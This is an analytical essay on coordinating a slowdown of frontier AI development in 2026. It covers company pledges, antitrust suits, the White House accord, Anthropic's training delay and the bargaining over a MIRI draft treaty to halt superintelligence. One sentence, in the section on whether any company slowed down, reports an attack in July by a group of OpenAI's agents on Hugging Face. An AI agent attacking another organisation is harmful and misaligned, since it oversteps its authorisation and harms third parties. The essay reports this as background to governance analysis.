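*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them gave a speed, a date or a condition for slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was not among the three, and when he praised the White House accord later that month,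 he wrote about controls and audits but not about speed.

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to agree not to push models past a set score until safety monitoring caught up. The score would measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower scores are better. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and the newest models score below 0.8. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, and he conceded that some techniques make a model more capable without changing its score.

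Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei published his second essay the same day. He wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and to let officials block unsafe training or releases.

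### Which steps depended on others

| Step | Who proposed or took it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for controlling the pace | Employees, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic | The US government and other countries |
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nobody else |
| Limits on pace in democratic countries | Amodei, with general support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Rival companies and the US government |
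| A speed limit that includes China | Amodei | Several governments |
| Internal controls and outside audits | The six companies in the White House accord | Nobody else |
| A shared limit on capability | Pachocki | Rival companies |
| A training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait | Anthropic | Nobody else |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Amodei | Congress |

Most of the steps that a company can take on its own let outsiders check it but don't make it slow down. The exceptions are Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait.

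AI developers have offered to take some steps if their rivals do too, but these offers are not yet full contingent commitments. A full commitment would specify who else must act, what they must do and how everyone would know they had done it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone set such conditions by requiring eleven ratifications from parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Nobody can yet hold out for better terms on the AI proposals, because there is no agreement text that lacks only one signature.

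Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post by a critic of the company. The critic called this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism seems fair for a pledge with that condition, since a single unwilling rival could release Anthropic from it. A pledge that depended on three named companies would be much harder to escape.

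The evaluators could make such promises more useful, because a company will not keep its side for long if it cannot tell whether the others are keeping theirs. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators may also depend on the company they examine, and a rival might reasonably want one that depends on it less. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

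### Who would have to take part

The answer depends mainly on how long the slowdown lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the November essay in which Amodei writes that the leading American companies are in most cases no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer of open-source AI tools, estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

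In the table, the leading company stops improving its models while an outsider continues at its usual pace. The outsider starts two months behind if it is an American rival, six if it is a follower and nine if it is a Chinese developer.

| Length of the stop | American rival | Follower | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Half a month behind | 4½ months behind | 7½ months behind |
| 4 months | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |
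| 8 months | 6 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 12 months | 10 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |

If the leader worked at half speed instead of stopping, each of these changes would take twice as long.

Among the leading American companies, the one in front could stop for six weeks without anyone's cooperation. A four-month stop would need at least Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, and probably Meta if it is close enough behind. Any one of them could take the lead by staying out, and the others would be reluctant to start if they expected this. Google may be the least certain participant. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan, notes that Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November. This is weak evidence that Google would refuse a joint slowdown, because it had not agreed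 to one at the time.

A law could remove each American company's veto. Amodei's September essay gives this as a reason for regulation, which would cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such a law would work somewhat like compulsory purchase of land, with a similar risk of forcing through a bad project.

**Followers and open-weight developers.** The table probably overstates the threat that a follower poses to the leaders. Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one, and followers have much less money and computing power. Some may also rely on *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so their progress would slow when the leaders' did. A follower that stayed out of a slowdown of a few months should therefore have little effect on the leaders' willingness to take part.

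Followers matter more if the aim is to prevent misuse, because attackers can use a model well behind the best. Axios notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and modify. An open-weight developer could stay out of the agreement and release a model that nobody can recall. The leaders might then see little point in expensive safeguards against misuse, although they could still have good reason to limit automated AI research.

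Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. If they slow down more than that lead allows, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Democratic countries could therefore slow down without China, but only for a limited time.

How much this matters depends on how long safety work takes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. thezvi thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei suggests, particularly because Chinese companies might catch up without then advancing much further.

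Chinese companies would also have to believe that the slowdown was not designed to keep them behind. Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but he also wants to keep controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

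*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies to this combination a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four cases, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the pause to catch up. The laggard stops doing this if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. On this view, sharing information about dangerous incidents with China could help an agreement more than tighter export controls would, although the controls might still gain time if no agreement is possible.

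### The followers' objection

Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would make the leaders' advantage permanent. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a blanket slowdown arranged in private would favour the few companies with the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

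Raising this objection does not make a follower a holdout or a free rider. Suppose that if every company froze at its current level, a follower would gain 2 from a safer world but lose 5 because it could never catch up. A *ceiling* would instead let every company develop models up to the leaders' current level but no further.

| Arrangement | Gain from safety | Commercial gain or loss | Total for the follower |
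|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone freezes | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| Everyone accepts the ceiling | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyone but the follower accepts the ceiling | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The follower would refuse the freeze even if refusing meant that nobody slowed down, because it prefers 0 to −3. A free rider would join in that situation, and a holdout would join on equal terms if it could not get better ones. The follower has a blocker's preferences, but it cannot block the freeze if the leaders can go ahead without it.

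A ceiling like the one Pachocki proposes would answer the main complaint, since a company whose models had not reached the limit could keep improving them. But the follower in the table would do better still by ignoring the ceiling. It could become a free rider once it caught up, so the ceiling would need enforcement. The leaders would also have to accept a smaller technical lead, which might make them less willing to slow down.

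Amodei's proposed waiting period would affect companies behind the leaders less than a freeze would. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), his rules would cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier, and the wait would apply to frontier models with much greater capabilities. A company well behind the leaders could continue without waiting. Bellamy's objection is therefore weaker against this plan than against a general freeze, although a company six months behind might still count as near the frontier.

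Compliance costs are a separate problem. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of that, and a company with $200 million would pay 10%. A government could pay part of the small company's bill, much as the ozone fund paid poorer countries for their extra compliance costs.

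Followers also want a say in the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write them while protected from antitrust law, according to the Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Giving smaller developers seats on the body that sets the standards, or leaving the decision to a legislature, would address this objection.

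These terms could also help show what a follower wants. A company that mainly fears being locked out of the market should be willing to accept a ceiling, a vote on the standards and help with its costs. If it refuses, it probably objects to any limit on its models or hopes to benefit from everyone else's restraint. Nobody appears to have offered these terms to any of the followers yet.

### Why companies cannot simply pay a holdout

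A land developer can offer a reluctant owner more money, and the United States could let Turkey buy fighter jets. AI companies have much less freedom to make side payments because they compete with one another. If OpenAI paid Google to delay a model, the payment would help keep a better product off the market.

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and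 Google made illegal deal*).

The claim may fail because the evidence Huamani describes consists of public statements: the July letter, Amodei's essay and the replies to it. Companies can share an opinion without having made a deal. A payment would remove that uncertainty, because it would need terms specifying what the recipient had to do in return.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). If they are right about the law, a company can safely slow down unconditionally, but a promise to slow down if named rivals do the same could count as an illegal agreement. That would be unfortunate, because parties that are afraid to move first usually protect themselves with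 conditional promises.

The waiver that Amodei requested might not allow payments. He described it as narrow and "for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understands it as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Paying a rival to accept such limits goes well beyond discussing them. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, but that does not settle whether companies could agree on a pace.

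Even if payments were legal, someone would have to enforce the deal. A developer who buys an option on Ann's plot can sue if she refuses to sell, but a company that paid a rival to slow down would first have to find out whether the rival had done so. That is hard because, from outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. If the contract broke antitrust law, a court would also be unlikely to enforce it.

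The form of payment also matters. A reluctant company may most want computing power, but that would also help it race ahead if the agreement collapsed. Cash has the same drawback to a lesser degree, since the company can spend it on chips. Land sales don't have this problem, because an owner who receives a high price can't use the money to build on the plot she sold.

A government could avoid some of these problems by paying for audits or giving public contracts to companies that comply. It could also require every company to slow down, so that no single company could hold out for a payment. Amodei writes in his November essay that universal compliance needs a legal mandate. Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them and burden their competitors.

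### What the White House accord does not bind

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process.

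None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore use different auditors and tests, and both could say they had complied. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

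The accord creates no holdout problem because the commitments do not depend on one another. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that they would adopt the controls whether or not a law required them. If one signatory broke its promise, the others would have no formal reason to abandon theirs. The accord is sturdier than an agreement that needs everyone, but only because it requires much less.

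The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common safety standards. Those meetings could eventually produce a shared way to measure progress, which any joint speed limit would need. But Cohere, the Institute of Foundation Models and Chinese developers did not sign the accord, so the meetings could confirm the followers' fear that their largest competitors will write the rules. The accord is not a law, so it presumably does not exempt the companies from antitrust law if they discuss speed at the meetings.

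### Whether any company slowed because others did

That autumn, Anthropic postponed the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and did not make the delay conditional on what anyone else did. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and protect it better against theft, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

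Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research can continue during the wait. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller internal research projects have continued throughout the pretraining delay.

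It is hard to say how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace applied to the delayed work, a six-week delay would lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. But Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but it does not suggest they were alarmed either.

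Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the dates. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Tech Trenches still believes that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. In that filing, Anthropic gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay.

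No company appears to have slowed down under a contingent commitment by early December. The closest thing to a chain of commitments came within hours of Amodei's essay, when Altman promised to admit the evaluators, but Anthropic had not made its own promise depend on OpenAI's. The essay was partly a reaction to an attack in July by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Eleven weeks after the essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

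In September, Sacks had challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals were just a bid for favourable regulation. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge. It also suggests that a short slowdown hurts a company less than the −2 in the opening example, where nobody would slow down without the others. Amodei has said that Anthropic had already given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, so it may be willing to wait longer than six weeks on its own. Neither delay shows that Anthropic would keep waiting after a rival overtook it.

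## A verification agreement on advanced AI: who would be required and what they could ask

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether other governments are limiting theirs. It can learn some of this from satellites and spies, but much of the rest only through inspections that the other governments allow. Each government can therefore withhold something the others want. How much it can ask in return depends on how well the others could manage without its cooperation.

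Two detailed proposals help identify the states that matter most. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses how well states could check one another's compliance with five kinds of AI agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further and draft a complete text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they fear it would cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

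### What inspectors would check

The MIRI draft bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the AI chips in their countries. Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and governments would ban research that makes training much more efficient.

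If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. That could happen often at first. Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put verification hardware in data centres. States would also build a data centre, checked by all sides, that could analyse confidential records without revealing them.

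Joining will probably require states to give up less over time. A state that signed now might have to shut down chips that it could keep running once verification hardware existed, so it could honestly ask for more compensation now than later.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, an agreement needs more parties than if training required a few enormous sites, because states with only small data centres matter too.

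### Which states each measure needs

The table combines the chip suppliers and powers that Scher and colleagues name with some inference about who could obstruct each measure.

| Measure | Who would be hard to replace | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | The United States, China and other states with very large stocks | Governments can make owners report their chips |
| Tracking new chips | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and China | They make the chips, the memory or the machines |
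| Inspecting data centres | Every state that hosts large ones | Inspectors need permission to enter |
| Checking training runs | The United States, China and the host state | The draft requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Restricting research | Mainly the United States and China | Most advanced AI development takes place there |

One or two countries dominate several parts of the chip industry. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. According to MIRI, two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

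An advanced chip can't be made without all of these suppliers, so an agreement may need only one of them to stop an outsider from making one. Suppose keeping chips from outsiders is worth 60 to the members, and controlling either the machines or the memory achieves 50 of this. The first supplier to join adds 50, and the second adds only 10. The last supplier can then ask for less than the first, which is the reverse of Carol's position in the land example.

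Taiwan is in a stronger position, because its factories already have the machines. If it stayed outside the agreement, the Netherlands could refuse to sell it new ones, but Taiwan could keep making chips as long as it could maintain the old ones.

Taiwan's status also raises a legal problem. China does not accept that Taiwan is a state, so it would probably reject a treaty that listed Taiwan among the states that must ratify. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors in under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would have no formal veto but could still block the agreement in practice by refusing to cooperate.

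Whether most other states would be required depends on the length of the halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. The two countries could therefore manage a one-year halt by themselves, but a twenty-year halt would need almost every country that could build a competitive AI industry.

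Hidden chips reduce how much a late joiner adds to the agreement's safety. In a post about secret projects, a MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s in one place could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. The researcher suggests that the number of hidden chips is likely low enough not to be a major concern, and expects it to shrink as chips wear out. If the number is closer to 500,000, bringing in a state with 5,000 chips would hardly change the danger, and that state could not ask for much in return for joining.

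### How the draft would enter into force

The draft sets deadlines counted from its entry into force, but no article specifies whose ratification that requires. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the risk of extinction from AI, has the same gap. Negotiators would therefore have to decide which countries must ratify before the treaty takes effect, the choice that caused so much trouble for the nuclear test ban.

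The agreement could copy the ozone treaty's solution and take effect once the countries that have ratified it together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the United States has 60%, China has 20%, and five other states have 4% each. With a threshold of 85%, the agreement could not start without both the United States and China, but any two of the other five would be enough to complete it. No small state would have a veto, and the text would not have to name any country. This rule would not require the Netherlands to join if it had few chips of its own, so the agreement might need a separate condition for the countries that supply chip-making equipment.

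Vetoes could also matter after the treaty started, and here the two MIRI texts differ sharply.

| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the governing council | The United States and China, at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Inspecting a suspicious site | Both must agree | A majority of the council |
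| Changing the training limits for more than 30 days | Either can veto | A majority of the council |
| Amending the treaty | The council, by consensus | Every party can block |

In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States or China could veto a short-notice inspection of its own territory. Each would also gather its own intelligence, which the other could not veto. But if one country saw something suspicious in satellite pictures and the other refused an inspection, the first could only live with the doubt, apply pressure or leave the agreement. In the other version, other governments could outvote the two powers and order an inspection, which avoids this problem but might make the agreement harder for them to accept.

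Each new decision gives a council member another chance to hold out. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a training limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days if either power objected. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations developers need to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years while one power vetoed every change, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could do what now takes 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. The ban on research is supposed to slow this progress. To the extent that it failed, the power less worried about the danger could ask for something in return for its agreement each time a limit needed tightening.

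Other states would have their best chance to bargain before they signed, because the two powers could later amend the agreement without their consent. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. Maryland had a similar reason to settle the question of the western lands before it ratified the Articles of Confederation.

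### What a third state could ask for

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a verification regime and want a third state, C, to join. C might host many data centres or make an important part. Suppose also, for illustration, that the agreement is worth 100 in total if C joins. Without C, the United States and China together get v and C gets nothing, so C's participation adds 100 − v.

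| | v = 0 | v = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Value that C adds | 100 | 30 |
| C's share if both sides are equally patient | 50 | 15 |
| C's share if delay costs the others three times as much | 75 | 22.5 |

The last row comes from the alternating-offers model, a standard theory of bargaining in which two sides take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Suppose each extra round reduces C's payoff by 1% and the others' payoff by 3%. Let x be C's share of the added value when C makes the offer, and y be C's share when the others make it.

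C will offer the others just enough to keep them from waiting for their turn to propose, so 1 − x = 0.97(1 − y). They will likewise offer C just enough to keep it from waiting, so y = 0.99x. Solving these equations gives C about 75.6% if it makes the first offer and 74.8% if the others do. As the rounds get shorter, both figures approach three quarters.

C's patience matters less here than whether the others can start without it. A very patient C gets 50 when v is 0 but only 22.5 when v is 70. The United States and China may therefore gain more by designing an agreement that works reasonably well without C than by trying to outlast it.

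This calculation assumes that they can start without C and keep talking to it. If starting ended the talks permanently, threatening to start would guarantee them only 70. C could offer them slightly more and keep almost 30, twice its share under an equal split. MIRI recommends building the coalition now and letting others join later, which would also reduce what a latecomer could demand.

C's share also depends on its fallback payoff. If C would gain 10 from staying outside, perhaps because companies moved there to avoid the rules, its joining would create a net gain of only 20. An equal split would give C its 10 plus half of that gain, or 20 in total. C would then be a free rider with a moderately good bargaining position.

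### Likely demands and the evidence for them

No government has negotiated over the MIRI draft, so what each would ask for is partly guesswork. The table separates the facts behind each possible demand from the conjecture.

| Possible demand | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from chip export controls | The United States restricts exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment | That China would make relief a condition of joining |
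| Exemptions for military sites | The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites | Which states would want a complete exemption |
| Limits on inspectors | China won a stricter voting rule for inspections under the test ban in 1996 | That it would ask for something similar for AI |
| Access to benefits | MIRI suggests offering computing power and technical help | How much a poorer state would ask for |
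| A seat on the council | Scher and colleagues expect states to negotiate over membership | Which states would insist on one |

China would get some relief from export controls simply by joining. The draft presumes that members may sell AI chips to one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues treat the two differently because chips are typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Without the approval requirement, a state could join, build up a chip industry and leave.

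This partly solves a problem from section eight, where compensation in computing power could help a company race ahead if the agreement collapsed. Chips in monitored buildings are less dangerous than chips a rival can use freely. The United States would still give up a lot, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Amodei, who wants to keep the export controls, would probably object to this part of the bargain.

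An exemption for military sites could ruin the agreement. If C exempted one base with 10,000 H100s, the others could not tell whether it was doing a banned training run there every other day. They would be better off offering C something else, just as the allies could offer Turkey fighter jets without weakening Sweden's membership. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover it anyway.

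As a compromise, the draft relies more on automatic checks at sensitive sites and gives foreign inspectors less access to them. Scher and colleagues warn that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair. A state with many military data centres would benefit more from the lighter rules, so other states might demand the same treatment for sites that need it less.

The draft already contains several limits on inspections that a cautious state might request. Each member would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Inspectors would need the member's approval and could pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Those inspecting training runs could not remove data or storage devices. These limits protect trade secrets but also leave some room to cheat, so if a state demanded tighter ones, other members could not tell from the demand whether it wanted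 to protect secrets or to cheat.

**Benefits.** A poor country has a legitimate reason to ask for help, because monitoring would cost a lot relative to the size of its economy. MIRI suggests that richer members pay part of this cost and let others use their computing clusters for useful work. If an agreement followed the ozone fund's rule on extra costs, a country would gain little by waiting.

**Council seats.** A council seat would be a larger concession than it looks, because every new member would bring another veto. Suppose each member has an independent 95% chance of approving a necessary change. Two members would both approve it 90% of the time, five members 77% of the time, and fifteen members only 46% of the time. A state that gained a seat by holding out could also hold out again later. The draft allows the United States and China to invite the state to their discussions as a non-voting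 participant instead.

### If only two powers are required

One objection is that this problem may not arise if the United States and China are the only required parties, since they can sign on the same day and neither is last. Each adds the same amount to the agreement, so whichever loses less by waiting should get the better terms. This is ordinary bargaining between two sides, and neither has the kind of advantage Carol had over Ann.

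The objection is right about the signing, but the two powers would still have to carry out the agreement. If the United States put its chips under monitoring first, China could ask for more before doing the same, just as Turkey asked for more after Sweden had changed its laws. The draft reduces this risk by giving both countries the same 120 days. They could reduce it further by registering comparable data centres in pairs, so that neither country got far ahead of the other.

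Scher and colleagues also describe a slower path. The two countries would start with joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and exchange confidential information about their most important systems. Limits on training would come later. This path would build on a 2024 agreement between them that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

Small steps put less at stake each time, which Buchanan and Tullock recommended as a remedy for stubborn bargaining. But small steps also create more occasions to bargain. A government might use a minor step, such as opening a hotline, to reopen an argument about chip exports. It would have less reason to do so if each step were useful to both sides on its own.

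A third state could still benefit from being last, depending on what the two powers had already given up. Under the draft, they keep their chips and can start training again if the agreement fails, like a land developer with a right to cancel. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would make cheating much slower, but it would also leave the two powers like a developer who has already paid Ann and Ben, and the third state could ask for more.

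### A leader that would rather race

The country in the lead may prefer no agreement. Suppose it expects to gain 40 by racing on if nothing goes wrong and to lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, while a halt is worth 0. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, racing is worth about 19 to it on average, and it would refuse to halt unless the others gave it at least that much. If it thinks the chance is 10%, racing is worth −64, and it would gain from the halt even if the others gave it nothing. Racing and halting are worth the same to it when the chance is just under 4%.

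A leader that sees little danger is a blocker if the others cannot offer it enough to join, while one that sees more danger can be a holdout but not a blocker. Evidence about the risk may therefore do more than concessions to persuade a leader to join. Harack and colleagues think that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can accept the danger that the recipient will misuse it. But a leader that is privately worried has reason to sound calm, like any holdout that pretends to be a blocker.

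Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. That is possible, but the draft offers little to a government that has studied the evidence and still thinks the risk is small.

### Threats against countries that stay out

Under the draft, only members could own or run large groups of AI chips, and they would normally refuse to export chips and equipment to non-members. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members. These measures resemble the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, and would probably work better on a small country that imports its chips than on one that makes its own.

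If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the draft would let members sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. Members could do this after sanctions and other pressure, or immediately in an emergency. The MIRI post on secret projects describes this as "verification at gunpoint", in which a reluctant country gets an ultimatum to accept monitoring or risk losing its AI infrastructure.

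Threats like these can reduce what C can ask for in return for joining. In the example with v = 70 and equal patience, C gets 15. If C would lose 20 to sanctions by staying out and the others would lose nothing, C would join for 5. But if the others would also lose 12 by imposing the sanctions, C could ask for 11, so most of the reduction would disappear. A strike that would make the others lose 50 is not a believable threat, because C's participation adds only 30. It would become believable if they thought that C's absence could lead to human extinction, and the draft depends on that belief.

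The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that training an AI model is an armed attack. Members would promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but an outsider would have made no such promise and could fight back.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent. They also mention North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A nuclear-armed country that refused to join would be much more dangerous to attack than Iran was.

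Coercion, like the compulsory purchase of land, can also force an agreement on a country that would really be worse off under it. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council would review each attack but decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike had gone too far.

### What AI tools could change

AI could help with these negotiations in two ways, by revealing what the parties need and by making their cooperation less necessary. Private information was a serious obstacle in the land experiments, and it could be one here. Suppose C's participation adds 30, and C needs either 10 or 25 to be no worse off for joining. The others think the two are equally likely and can make only one offer. Offering 10 succeeds half the time and leaves them 20 when it does, for an average gain of 10. Offering 25 always succeeds but leaves them only 5. They therefore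 offer 10, and half the time they lose a deal that would have benefited everyone.

An AI mediator that asked C for its minimum would not solve this. If C needed 10, it would say 25 because it would expect to get more, even if the mediator kept its answer secret. The same incentive to overstate causes Mailath and Postlewaite's result about large groups of landowners, and a faster computer would not remove it.

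A tool that could check C's costs would be more useful. In the ozone case, India asked for $250 million to stop making CFCs, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. The jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose might allow a similar check on secret records. C could submit its accounts, and the others would learn only whether its claim was reasonable. Harack and colleagues intend the data centre for checking compliance, so this use is speculative. It would also work better for the cost of an inspection than for a government's fear of falling behind, which no accounts can show.

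Better monitoring could do more, because it raises v. Satellites can already find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s from their size, heat and electricity supply. AI might search satellite images faster and notice smaller sites. MIRI also expects that inspectors could check training code for forbidden methods automatically, so fewer foreigners would need to enter a building. If such tools raised v from 0 to 70 by letting the United States and China manage without C's help, C's share under an equal split would fall from 50 to 15.

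Harack and colleagues point out, however, that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations from outside, so the most important checks would still need the host's permission. Watching a country also does not stop it, so in the opening example A and B would gain nothing from a perfect view of C racing ahead of them.

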